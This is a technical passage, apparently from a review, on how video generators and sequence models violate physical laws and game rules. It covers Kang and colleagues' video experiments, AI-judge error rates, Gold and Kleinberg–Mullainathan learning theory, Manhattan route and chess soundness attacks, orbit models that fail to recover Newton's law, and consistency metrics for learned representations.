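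Using more training videos or a larger model did little to reduce errors outside the training range. A model with 89.5 million parameters had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

Kang and colleagues got a different result when they tested new combinations of familiar objects. In their simulator, four objects, chosen from eight types, fall and collide with one another and with a red ball. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the 70 possible sets of four and kept 10 for testing. People then judged whether each generated video looked physically abnormal.

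| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table doesn't fully separate their effects. But the model trained on 0.6 million videos already did well on familiar combinations, which suggests it mainly lacked variety. The smaller model's 24% shows model size matters too.

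Kang and colleagues conclude that, outside its training range, their video model imitates the most similar training case instead of applying a general law. They trained the model on fast balls that all moved to the right, then gave it a slow ball. In the generated video, the ball sped up towards the training speeds. When they added mirrored videos to the training set, some slow balls moving right suddenly reversed direction.

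The researchers also tested which features determine what the model treats as similar. In one experiment, all the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square right after the initial frames. It did the equivalent in all 1,400 test cases. Experiments with other pairs of features ranked their influence, from strongest to weakest, as colour, size, velocity and shape.

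The rules "blue things are square" and "objects keep their shape" both held throughout that training set. A blue ball already breaks the first rule, so a model can continue the video correctly only by applying the second. The model instead turned the ball into a square, which restored the accidental rule and broke the physical one. This is a clear case of underspecification, because nothing in the training data marked one rule as more important than the other.

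### Which violations more data removes

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues helps separate errors that more data can fix from those it can't. They trained a model on videos of balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When a ball started at a speed between these ranges, its speed drifted towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the model mostly got the speed right. Including some examples from inside the gap also helped, without increasing the total number of videos.

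For collisions, the team left blocks of starting speeds for the two balls out of the training data. The error was small when training examples surrounded the missing block and large when the block lay outside the region they covered.

Violations therefore tend to shrink when more data fills gaps between known cases or adds new combinations of known objects. The stray samples between Aithal and colleagues' clusters are violations of this kind. Violations beyond the range of the data persisted at every size that Kang and colleagues tried. More data can remove such a violation by extending the range, but the case then falls within the range. The exact rules in Han and colleagues' tasks don't fit this pattern, because the models broke them within the training distribution and larger training sets did not solve the problem. Those models were small, so much larger ones might still learn such rules.

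The videos do contain enough information to learn the laws. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested a method that represents the motion as a program. With 10 or 100 training videos, the method predicted speeds outside the training range more accurately than diffusion models trained on up to 3 million videos.

Models that represent the scene explicitly may also extrapolate better. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) compared a simulator that stores objects in three dimensions with a fine-tuned version of Cosmos, a general video model. Neither model had seen a scene without ground in training. When the researchers removed the ground, the simulator's objects kept moving in a physically consistent way, while Cosmos often left them hanging in the air. The comparison slightly favours the simulator, because the ground can be deleted cleanly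 from its scene, while Cosmos receives an edited picture.

*PhyCo* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for video generators. After training only on simulations of bouncing balls, its model could control how a person rebounds from a trampoline. But the method adds physical controls to an existing video generator, which had presumably been trained on videos of people jumping. The result suggests that a model can transfer a property such as bounciness to familiar scenes, which is easier than predicting motion unlike anything in its training data.

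### The strongest generators in 2026

Outsiders don't know what is in the huge collections of images and videos that commercial generators learn from. They can check whether a generated scene breaks a physical law, but they can rarely tell how far the scene is from the training data.

Image and video generators failed often on several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng et al., 2025) concluded that larger models and better prompts were not enough to solve its tests of physical common sense. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that in generated videos objects generally fall and liquids flow, but that the models don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

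The rules need careful wording. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks each video against five physical laws and marks each law as kept or broken. The first is worded "Objects does not move without external forces", but under Newton's first law a moving object keeps moving unless a force acts on it. Read literally, the benchmark's wording would make Kang and colleagues' ball, which moves at constant speed, a violation. The rule against floating also needs an exception for balloons.

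In *WorldCast*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 systems on longer processes, such as assembling an object, folding a towel or carrying out a science experiment. In each of the 320 cases, the system receives text and pictures and has to generate a sequence of images showing what happens next. An AI judge marks each sequence from 0 to 3 on whether it completes the task, whether each change has a plausible cause, and whether objects keep their identity and appearance. The final score is a weighted average of these marks, rescaled to 100.

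| System | Output | Physical simulation | Logic and rules | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | Images | 69.6 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Images | 70.6 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Video | 53.4 | 17.7 | 47.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Images | 56.1 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini Omni | Video | 50.2 | 16.2 | 41.6 |
| Wan 3.0 | Video | 47.3 | 17.2 | 39.9 |
| SenseNova-U1 (best open-source) | Images | 24.6 | 5.9 | 20.1 |

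These scores can't be read as violation rates, because a sequence in which nothing impossible happens still loses points if it doesn't complete the task. Nor does the average show how failures are distributed, since 72.8 could come from many slightly flawed sequences or from a smaller number of complete failures. The table also compares the systems only with one another. Scoring real photographs of the same processes in the same way would show how close to 100 a faultless sequence can get.

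GPT-Image-2.5 improved on its predecessor overall but scored one point lower in physical simulation. The drop is too small to mean much, but the lack of improvement suggests that general progress doesn't automatically improve physical simulation.

Much of a system's consistency may come from the language model that plans the images. Nano Banana Pro's overall score rose from 42.8 to 61.2 when Yan and colleagues paired it with GPT-6 Astra, the language model used with GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-Image-2.5 normally alternates between text and images, so the language model can guide each step. When it had to draw all the steps in one grid, its score for logic and rules fell from 74.3 to 23.0, while its score for physical simulation fell by only 7.8 points.

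The physical simulation score rose from 69.6 to 86.2 when GPT-6 Astra could inspect and revise the images. It reached 88.6 when the model also had to build the scene in code first, though a single run could take more than an hour. So the same image generator can produce far fewer visible errors when another model checks its images.

As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt said that it falls. To test whether the generator itself has learned that objects fall, the tester should describe the starting situation in the prompt and leave out the result. The tester also has to switch off any component that rewrites the prompt, or at least record what it adds. If the question is whether a finished product makes impossible videos, the test should include all of the product's components.

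### Errors made by automated judges

Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge and gave it human-written notes on what to look for in each case. For the video systems, GPT-6 Astra first selected the frames that showed the required steps. A judge that sees only these frames can't detect a violation that happens between them, such as a ball passing through a wall, so the video scores may not reflect every violation.

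To check the judge, six experts compared outputs from five of the systems without knowing which system had made them. The judge agreed with the experts' majority choice in at least 86% of cases. Across the five systems, win rates according to the judge and the experts had a correlation of at least 0.97. This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence that the judge detects single violations, because a judge can rank a good system above a poor one while missing many errors in both.

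There is reason to expect such misses, because when Vo and colleagues showed vision-language models a dog with five legs, the models usually said it had four. A judge that makes the same mistake would overlook an extra leg in a generated image, which is the kind of error it should catch. Notes for the judge help only if their author foresaw the problem. The revision loop removes the errors that GPT-6 Astra detects, so if GPT-5.5 misses similar errors to Astra, the score may rise more than the true quality does.

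Some violations are also invisible in any single frame. A ball that falls as slowly as it would on the Moon looks natural, and its motion is wrong only if the scene is on Earth. Octadion, Sundana and Yudistira (2026), in *Operator-Mismatch Contrastive Learning for World-Relative Trajectory Coherence*, studied this problem with small networks that score simulated motion. Each network was given examples of objects moving under a hidden law, such as a particular strength of gravity, and then scored possible continuations. One network picked the true continuation over corrupted ones about 99% of the time, but did no better than chance when the alternative was a valid motion under a different law. Its training had included no such alternatives, and adding them raised its performance well above chance. The study didn't test large vision-language models, but any judge tested only on obviously broken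 videos could have the same gap without anyone noticing.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low violation rate. Let v be the true rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of faultless samples that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = s·v + f·(1 − v).

Suppose the judge catches 90% of videos with violations and wrongly flags 5% of faultless ones. If 40% of a generator's videos contain violations, the measured rate is 39%. If only 2% do, the measured rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged videos are faultless. As generators improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the measured rate.

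If a judge flags a share s of videos that contain violations and a share f of videos that don't, and it flags a share m of the generated videos, the true rate of violations is (m − f)/(s − f). The tester can estimate f by running real footage through the same procedure, much as Kang and colleagues measured their program's error on the simulator's own videos. Estimating s requires videos with known violations, including motion that would be correct under a different physical law. Both s and f can change with the type of scene, so a judge that works well on bouncing balls needs to be checked again before it scores hands or shadows.

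## Testing sequence models in worlds whose rules are known

AI models used to score generated images and videos make mistakes. Testers can avoid this problem by using chess games or city routes, because a short program can check every move against the rules and every turn against the map. Unusual inputs are also easy to produce. Random legal moves soon lead to a chess position unlike any in a collection of human games, and the rules still determine which moves are legal there.

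### Soundness and completeness

Let s be a sequence, such as the moves of a chess game so far, and let W(s) be the set of valid next steps. A sequence model assigns a probability to each possible next step, and a decoding policy m chooses one of them, for example always the most probable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if

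m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every valid sequence s that has at least one valid continuation. A single illegal move after a single legal game disproves soundness, however rarely anyone would play that game. Soundness also depends on the decoding policy, since a model may be sound when it always plays its most probable move and unsound when it samples from several.

A model is complete if it can produce every valid continuation. A chess model that always produced the same legal move in a given position would be sound but far from complete. A model that is both sound and complete can produce exactly the continuations that the rules allow.

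### What valid examples can teach

In 1967, Mark Gold studied whether a learner can work out the rules from valid examples alone. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes his setting as a game. An adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid sequences, from a list that the learner knows. It then presents every sequence in that language, one at a time and in any order. After each example the learner guesses the language, and it succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can succeed in general, even for simple families such as the languages that finite automata can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them.

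Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a short proof that uses integers instead of sequences. The list contains every evenly spaced infinite set of integers, such as "all integers", "all integers from 0 up" and "every third integer from −7 up". The adversary presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the learner must guess "from 0 up", because that is the correct answer if the numbers continue this way forever. As soon as it does, the adversary presents −1 and continues counting up until the learner guesses "from −1 up". Then it presents −2, and so on. Over the whole infinite process the adversary presents every integer, so the correct answer is "all integers", and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

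A learner can easily produce valid new numbers from the same list without identifying the spacing. If it has seen 4 and 10, the spacing must divide 6, so 16, 22 and 28 are all valid whether the spacing is 1, 2, 3 or 6. More generally, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any collection of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a learner can reach a point after which everything it generates is new and valid. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes generation as far more tractable than identification.

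The proof cannot rely on the obvious method described in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), which is to generate from the first language on the list until an example contradicts it, then move to the next. This method fails because valid examples never contradict a language that is too permissive. If the learner's current rules let bishops move in any direction, no legal game will contradict them.

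Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method therefore favours strict candidates. At step t it takes the first t languages on the list and discards those that the examples contradict. Of the rest, it keeps each language that lies inside every surviving language before it, so the ones it keeps are nested. After some step the true language is always among them, because the examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. From then on, the last language kept lies inside the true one, so anything the learner takes from it is valid. But that last language may keep shrinking, so the learner may produce only a narrow part of what is valid. This is why Balogh and Jelasity test models for soundness but not for completeness.

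*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that, under the theorem, the point at which the learner's outputs become valid can depend on the language and on the order of the examples. The learner also gets no feedback to show that it has reached this point. Soundness is harder to achieve, because a sound model must continue any valid sequence that a tester supplies. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a version for supplied prompts, but it requires either that every language on the list can continue the prompt at any length or that the learner can answer further questions about the languages. The theorem is also about a purpose-built algorithm, not a Transformer trained by gradient descent.

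Gold's result concerns what a learner can guarantee across a whole family of languages, so it doesn't rule out a model that learns chess perfectly. If the family is finite, a learner can always identify the language eventually, but no fixed number of examples guarantees this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, "all sequences" and "all sequences of even length". A million even-length examples fit both, so they don't determine what a model should do with an odd-length sequence.

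### Why a high score on single steps misleads

Many tests of sequence models report the share of next steps that are valid. If 99.75% of a chess model's moves are legal and errors are independent, a game of 75 moves, counting both players' moves, has about an 83% chance (0.9975^75) of containing no illegal moves. That chance rises to 98.5% if 99.98% of moves are legal, and falls below 2% if 94.65% are. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few games, more games will have no illegal moves than calculated here. If they cluster in unfamiliar positions, a score from ordinary games is weak evidence of how the model performs in those positions.

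Per-step scores can also be high for a model that has learned nothing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example based on the game Connect-4 in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks any of the seven at random plays a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

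The example works because different boards can allow the same next moves for a long time. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. But this continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with the same valid next moves, the shortest such continuation has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are valid from both boards. A test that checks only the next move can't detect a model that confuses these boards.

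### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied tests based on this idea to taxi rides in New York. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". The team trained Transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

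The models were excellent by ordinary measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest. Nearly 100% of single turns were valid. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from the model's internal representation in more than 90% of cases.

The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same turns are valid from there, so the model should accept the same continuations after both routes. It accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 0.01. The team drew 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other. The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different states. Its recall is calculated from the continuations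 that are valid after one route but not the other, and is the share of these that the model accepts after the right route and rejects after the other.

The table also shows how many routes stayed valid when the team forced detours on the models. At each turn, there was a fixed probability that the team would replace the model's choice with a random valid turn from which the destination could still be reached.

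| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Like the check for "grin, no cat", the compression test shows that a model has made an error but not where. The model may have accepted an impossible turn after one route or rejected a possible one after the other. The second kind of error makes a model incomplete but not unsound. It probably explains much of the low recall in the two models trained on shortest routes, since their training data contains no pointless but valid turns. Balogh and Jelasity also object that the scores depend on an arbitrary probability threshold, although Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds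 and other rules for accepting a continuation.

The random-walk model passes the compression test every time when the continuations are one turn long, but only half the time when they run to the end, so testing only one step ahead would have missed the problem.

The detours are a more direct test of soundness, since every sequence up to the model's next turn is valid. For a model trained on shortest routes, a route with a detour is off-distribution, much like the missing corner (1,0) for the cat and grin detectors. Forcing one turn in a hundred made almost a third of its routes fail. The random-walk model, whose training data included aimless turns, did far better, though its success rate fell to 51% when the team forced its least likely valid turn three times out of four. It was also trained on three times as many sequences as the traffic model of the same size, so the variety of its data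 may not explain the whole difference. The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games handled detours that caused a model trained on championship games to fail.

To show what the violations look like, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm uses the real intersections and streets, and invents a street only when a route can't be followed otherwise, choosing the one that makes the most of the remaining route valid. The resulting map had streets that left an intersection in one direction while supposedly heading in another, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, the team introduced random errors into valid routes at the same rate as the model's. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not just random.

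The network doesn't necessarily store the strange map, because the algorithm had to fit all the routes onto a single map and the model may have no single map behind them. The starting points and destinations were also drawn uniformly instead of following the training distribution, and about 20% of the random-walk model's routes between them were invalid, a much higher rate than on the usual test pairs.

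### Twenty-four chess models and five adversaries

Detours only lead a model away from familiar routes. Balogh and Jelasity instead searched for sequences on which a model fails, as testers do with classifiers, but allowed only legal moves. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using the GPT-2 architecture, six datasets, and four training objectives.

Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between the chess engine Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game is longer than 150 moves. The basic objective is to predict the next token. Most moves consist of two tokens, the starting square and the destination. The second objective is to spread probability evenly over all legal options. The other two objectives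 add a linear probe to each of these and train it, together with the model, to predict which piece stands on each square.

On games they had not seen, the models trained on small datasets made legal moves 94.65% to 96.71% of the time, and those trained on the largest datasets did so 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

In the attacks, an adversary plays White against the model and wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly ends the game. The model always plays its most probable move. Balogh and Jelasity tested each model from 1,000 openings of ten moves taken from its training data. The table shows how often five adversaries succeeded against two models trained to predict the next token, one on 10 million random games and one on the Lichess games. In the last column, the games open with 60 random legal moves instead of ten moves from the training data.

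| White's choice among its legal moves | Random games | Lichess | Lichess, 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any move, at random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The one the model finds most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| The one the model finds least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| The one after which a probe misreads the board most | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| The one that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

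The last adversary, the illegal move oracle, was the strongest against every model. For each legal move, it finds the highest probability the model would assign to any illegal reply, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. It succeeded at least 97% of the time against the twelve models trained on random games, and none of the 24 models was sound.

The two models in the table make legal moves almost equally often in ordinary games, 99.86% and 99.85% of the time, yet the strongest attack succeeds far more often against one than the other. More training data generally helped. As the number of random training games rose from 500,000 to 10 million, the success rate of a randomly moving opponent fell from 95% to 67%. The strongest adversary's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%, so testing with random opponents alone would have overstated the progress towards soundness.

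The Lichess model looks nearly sound against weak opponents, but it loses most of this advantage after unfamiliar openings. After 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves, the strongest adversary succeeded in 67%, 79% and 86% of games. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a model trained on good play concentrates on a few sensible moves, which pulls the game back towards familiar positions. This is another case of underspecification, because we can't tell from ordinary Lichess games how the model will treat the positions it normally avoids.

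The Lichess model may also appear sounder partly because its games were shorter. Against a random opponent, they lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on random games, so it had fewer chances to break a rule. The Lichess model failed on about 0.4% of its moves and the other model on about 1.3%, which makes the gap threefold instead of sixfold.

The decoding policy also matters. When the Lichess model sampled from its four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the strongest adversary's success rate from ordinary openings rose from about 39% to 65%.

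Some of the counted failures are debatable. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because someone resigns, and the training data mark these endings with the same token as checkmate. A Lichess model that ends an unfinished game is imitating what people do. Such endings account for most of the successes of the adversary that plays the moves the model rates most probable. Illegal moves were usually the main cause of the strongest adversary's successes, but about half of its successes against the model trained on 10 million random games were false endings. These are clear errors, because nobody resigns in random games.

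An illegal move only partly reveals what went wrong. A model that moves a piece from an empty square, or moves its opponent's piece, has failed to track the board. A model that moves a pinned piece may have failed to track the board or failed to learn the rule. The strongest adversary provoked relatively more errors of the second kind, such as moving a piece that can't move or moving it in the wrong direction. Models trained on random games had trouble mostly with the king, and the next-token models trained on the large collections of skilled play had trouble mostly with pawns.

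### Failure beyond the length of the training games

The Lichess model trained to spread its probability over all legal moves had the best per-move score, 99.98%. By the calculation above, 98.5% of its 75-move games should have no illegal moves. But when Balogh and Jelasity had it play both sides, it made an illegal move in 91.6% of games, and a random opponent beat it just as often.

The reason is mostly game length. This model has learned which moves are legal but not which are good, so its games are long. Against a random opponent, they lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, close to the 150-move limit of the training data. Many of the models, especially those trained on large datasets with this objective, became extremely unreliable once a game passed that limit. Testers should therefore report sequence lengths along with a sequence model's violation rate, and give separate rates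 for below and above the training length.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't rely on an abstract representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler possible cause is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest game. These untrained vectors could disrupt the output even if the network tracked the board well. The team's second set of 24 models gives this explanation some support. They used the LLaMA architecture, which encodes positions differently, and some of them kept playing legal moves past the limit. But the LLaMA models were less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150, so untrained position vectors can't explain the failures in general.

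### Board-state probes and the chosen moves

If a model used an internal board to choose its moves, corrupting that board should lead to illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with the adversary that tries to make a probe decode the position incorrectly. The probe is linear and takes the network's last layer as input. It gives each of the 64 squares one of 13 labels, either empty or one of six kinds of piece in either colour.

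The adversary made the probe much less accurate, but it was poor at provoking illegal moves. Against the Lichess next-token model, it succeeded about 6% of the time, less often than random play. The probe's errors usually did not explain the illegal moves this model made, since 81% of them were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded.

Training the probe jointly with the model made little difference. The joint probes for the largest datasets classified close to 100% of squares correctly, yet the strongest adversary still beat the Lichess next-token model about 35% of the time, compared with 39% without joint training. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change to the last layer that would improve the move with the change that would improve the probe's answer. In every model the directions of these two changes were almost at right angles, as one would expect if the two outputs use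 separate parts of the representation.

So a probe that decodes the board correctly is poor evidence that a model will play legally. But the experiment doesn't show that the network ignores the board. The probe uses only the last layer, and earlier layers may have used information about the pieces to work out the move, as some researchers argue for Othello-GPT, a similar model of another board game. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the representation in those layers and see whether the moves change.

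### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the chess and Manhattan examples, the violations appear in the model's own output, but a model can also produce almost perfect sequences without having learned the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals. On new systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

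Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, without knowing why planets follow them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits and many other things besides. It gives the force between two bodies as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team tested whether the model had anything like Newton's law to build on when it learned a new task.

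The inductive-bias probe tests a model's behaviour and is unrelated to the linear probes that read activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. The tester first defines the true state of the world, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets. The tester then fine-tunes the model many times, each time on a small set of examples whose labels depend only on that state, and studies its predictions on new inputs. If the model relies on the state, its predictions should be alike for inputs with the same state and usually differ for inputs with different states.

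For the orbits, the team used 100 such datasets of 100 examples each. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. It also did badly when fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet. The team then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and got five unrelated formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When the predictions came from a simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

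This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Transformer. When the sun is far heavier than a planet, the planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the path alone doesn't determine the force. The nearest-neighbour method, however, received the masses as input. The team partly corrected for this by including two known force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance was left to account for. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal the mass ratio, and again failed to recover the law.

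The five formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence about what the model uses instead. A formula search always returns something, and if the predictions are poor, it will fit different noise in each sample, so finding five formulas doesn't show that the model follows five laws.

In a simpler experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several architectures to predict the moves of an agent that moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Every model's top prediction was always a legal move, but a model could achieve this by always predicting that the agent stays put. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the Transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that lead to different positions. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the models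 were worse at distinguishing positions that allow the same moves, such as the three in the middle, than positions that allow different ones. Next-step training rewards a model for knowing which moves are possible now, so the model may neglect differences that matter only later, which a one-step test also misses.

### From small models to frontier systems

The violation rates of these models shouldn't be applied to frontier systems, because the models are tiny by current standards and were trained on only one kind of data. A chess model with 86 million parameters was never trained on a rulebook and can't write out the position before it moves, while a frontier language model was trained on many and can work step by step or write a program that tracks the board.

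The lessons about testing carry over better to frontier models. A model of any size can have a high per-step score and still be unsound, and the compression test doesn't depend on how a model was built. Testers also know exactly what the small models were trained on, as they do with Kang and colleagues' video models. They have to measure a frontier model's violation rate separately.

Vafa and colleagues ran a version of their compression test on large language models from 2023 and 2024. The models received clues about how three people were seated in three seats, then judged whether a further statement could be true. Different sets of clues that allow the same seating arrangements should lead to the same judgements. The researchers let all the models reason step by step.

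| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but in most of the tests it judged the same statement differently after equivalent clues. The scoring exaggerates this inconsistency, because each test compared five statements across a pair of clue sets and a single disagreement counted as failure. GPT-4 scored about 0.21, as would a model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time with independent errors. It may therefore have made only occasional mistakes, with no deeper confusion about the seating. Either way, its perfect score on the puzzles with one solution did not reveal the contradictions.

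The orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model a planet's position at 450 points along its path, with the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the others. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the values to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

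The task was solvable because the masses don't change along an orbit, so the force multiplied by the squared distance should be constant, and one known value determines all the others. In the published example prompt, this product agrees to within about 0.05% at the two points whose values are shown. The three models can surely state Newton's law, so the result suggests that they failed to recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and each answer required a sequence of hundreds of small numbers, so some of the errors may come from arithmetic slips or from skipping some of the calculation.

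Neither experiment compared the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning should help, because a model that writes down the position after each move no longer has to recover it from the whole game. But the seating puzzles show that reasoning doesn't guarantee consistent judgements. Reasoning also helped little in Alzahrani and colleagues' counting test, where the difficulty was in reading the picture rather than applying a rule.

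More recent models can be much more consistent when they are given the information they need, as three leading models were on the supplied route in *Seeking in Space*. That test measured agreement between answers about a scene, so it doesn't show how well the models follow an exact set of rules over a long sequence.

A tester could use the chess method to measure the effect of reasoning by having the same model reply to the same games once directly and once after reasoning. The games should include random openings of several lengths because, as with the Lichess model, tests on familiar openings reveal little. They should also include pairs of move orders that lead to the same position, with the same castling and en passant rights, to check whether the model considers the same moves legal in both. The strongest adversary needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't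 provide, but a tester can estimate them by sampling several replies to each candidate move. If the system can run code, the tester should also test it with code execution switched off, because a chess library will reject illegal moves whether or not the model has learned the rules.

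## Testing whether internal representations obey the constraints

Balogh and Jelasity found that a probe can read the board almost perfectly from a chess model that still plays illegal moves. Conversely, a network may give correct outputs but compute them in a way that would break the rules elsewhere. To check for this, a tester can train probes for the concepts in a constraint, apply them to representation vectors that no training input produced, and see whether the probes' answers still obey the constraint.

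The tester can get such vectors from unusual inputs, draw them at random, or edit the vector of an ordinary input. For the cat and grin detectors, a real image at the point (1,−2) would be hard to find, but if a network computes "curve" and "fur" internally, the tester can set them to those values directly. However, there may be no input that produces those values, in which case a violation at that point may not matter.

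### Consistency and coherence as numbers

*Formalizing Consistency and Coherence of Representation Learning* (Strömfelt, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this kind of test. Its main example is order. An encoder turns each image into a vector. Each relation decoder, a probe that takes two vectors at once, then outputs a belief between 0 and 1 that a relation such as "greater than" holds between the two images. The vectors and decoders together form a soft structure.

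The test applies every decoder to every ordered pair of images from a finite set. If the resulting beliefs are independent probabilities, the probability of a complete list of yes-or-no answers is the product of the probabilities of its entries. The consistency of the soft structure is the total probability of all the lists that satisfy every constraint, and the structure is ε-consistent if this total is at least 1 − ε. Two soft structures that share their decoders but have different images and encoders are ε-coherent if both are ε-consistent. For example, a coherent set of decoders could consistently order both digits by value and stacks of blocks by height.

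The exact total is rarely computable. A hundred images and five relations give 50,000 answers, so there are 2^50,000 possible lists. Strömfelt and colleagues therefore use a simpler loss. For every way of filling a constraint with images, they compute the probability p that the constraint is satisfied, then average −ln p.

Suppose the beliefs are 0.9 for "a is greater than b", 0.9 for "b is greater than c" and only 0.2 for "a is greater than c". Transitivity fails when the first two statements are true and the last is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. It holds with probability 0.352, so the loss is −ln 0.352, or about 1.04. If the last belief were also 0.9, the loss would be about 0.08.

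Adversarial search uses the same product to measure the degree of violation, but here the logarithm penalizes confident contradictions heavily. A violation with probability 0.999 receives a penalty of 6.9, about the same as the total for fifty triples on which the decoder outputs 0.5 throughout, whereas a violation rate would count it once.

A decoder that never answers "greater" satisfies transitivity perfectly, so the loss means little unless we also know the decoder's accuracy. The loss is also much less strict than the exact definition. If the loss is L, a single instance of the constraint typically holds with probability e^−L, but the probability that all instances hold together can be far lower.

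### From digits to stacks of blocks

The team used the measure to study transfer. They trained an encoder and five decoders ("greater", "equal", "less", "successor" and "predecessor") on handwritten digits. Then they froze the successor decoder and trained a new encoder on pictures of block stacks, in which the order depends on the height of a single red block. The new encoder's only training signals came from reconstructing the pictures and from the successor decoder. The other four decoders had not been trained on block stacks. But the successor relation logically determines the other four, so decoders that had learned order as one concept should have worked immediately.

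The experiment compared five designs. The dynamic comparator, which the team invented for this purpose, subtracts one vector from the other and uses the size or sign of the difference. The plain network has no special structure. TransR, NTN and HolE come from research on databases of facts. Each loss in the table is the larger of the losses on digits and blocks, at the best training setting for that column.

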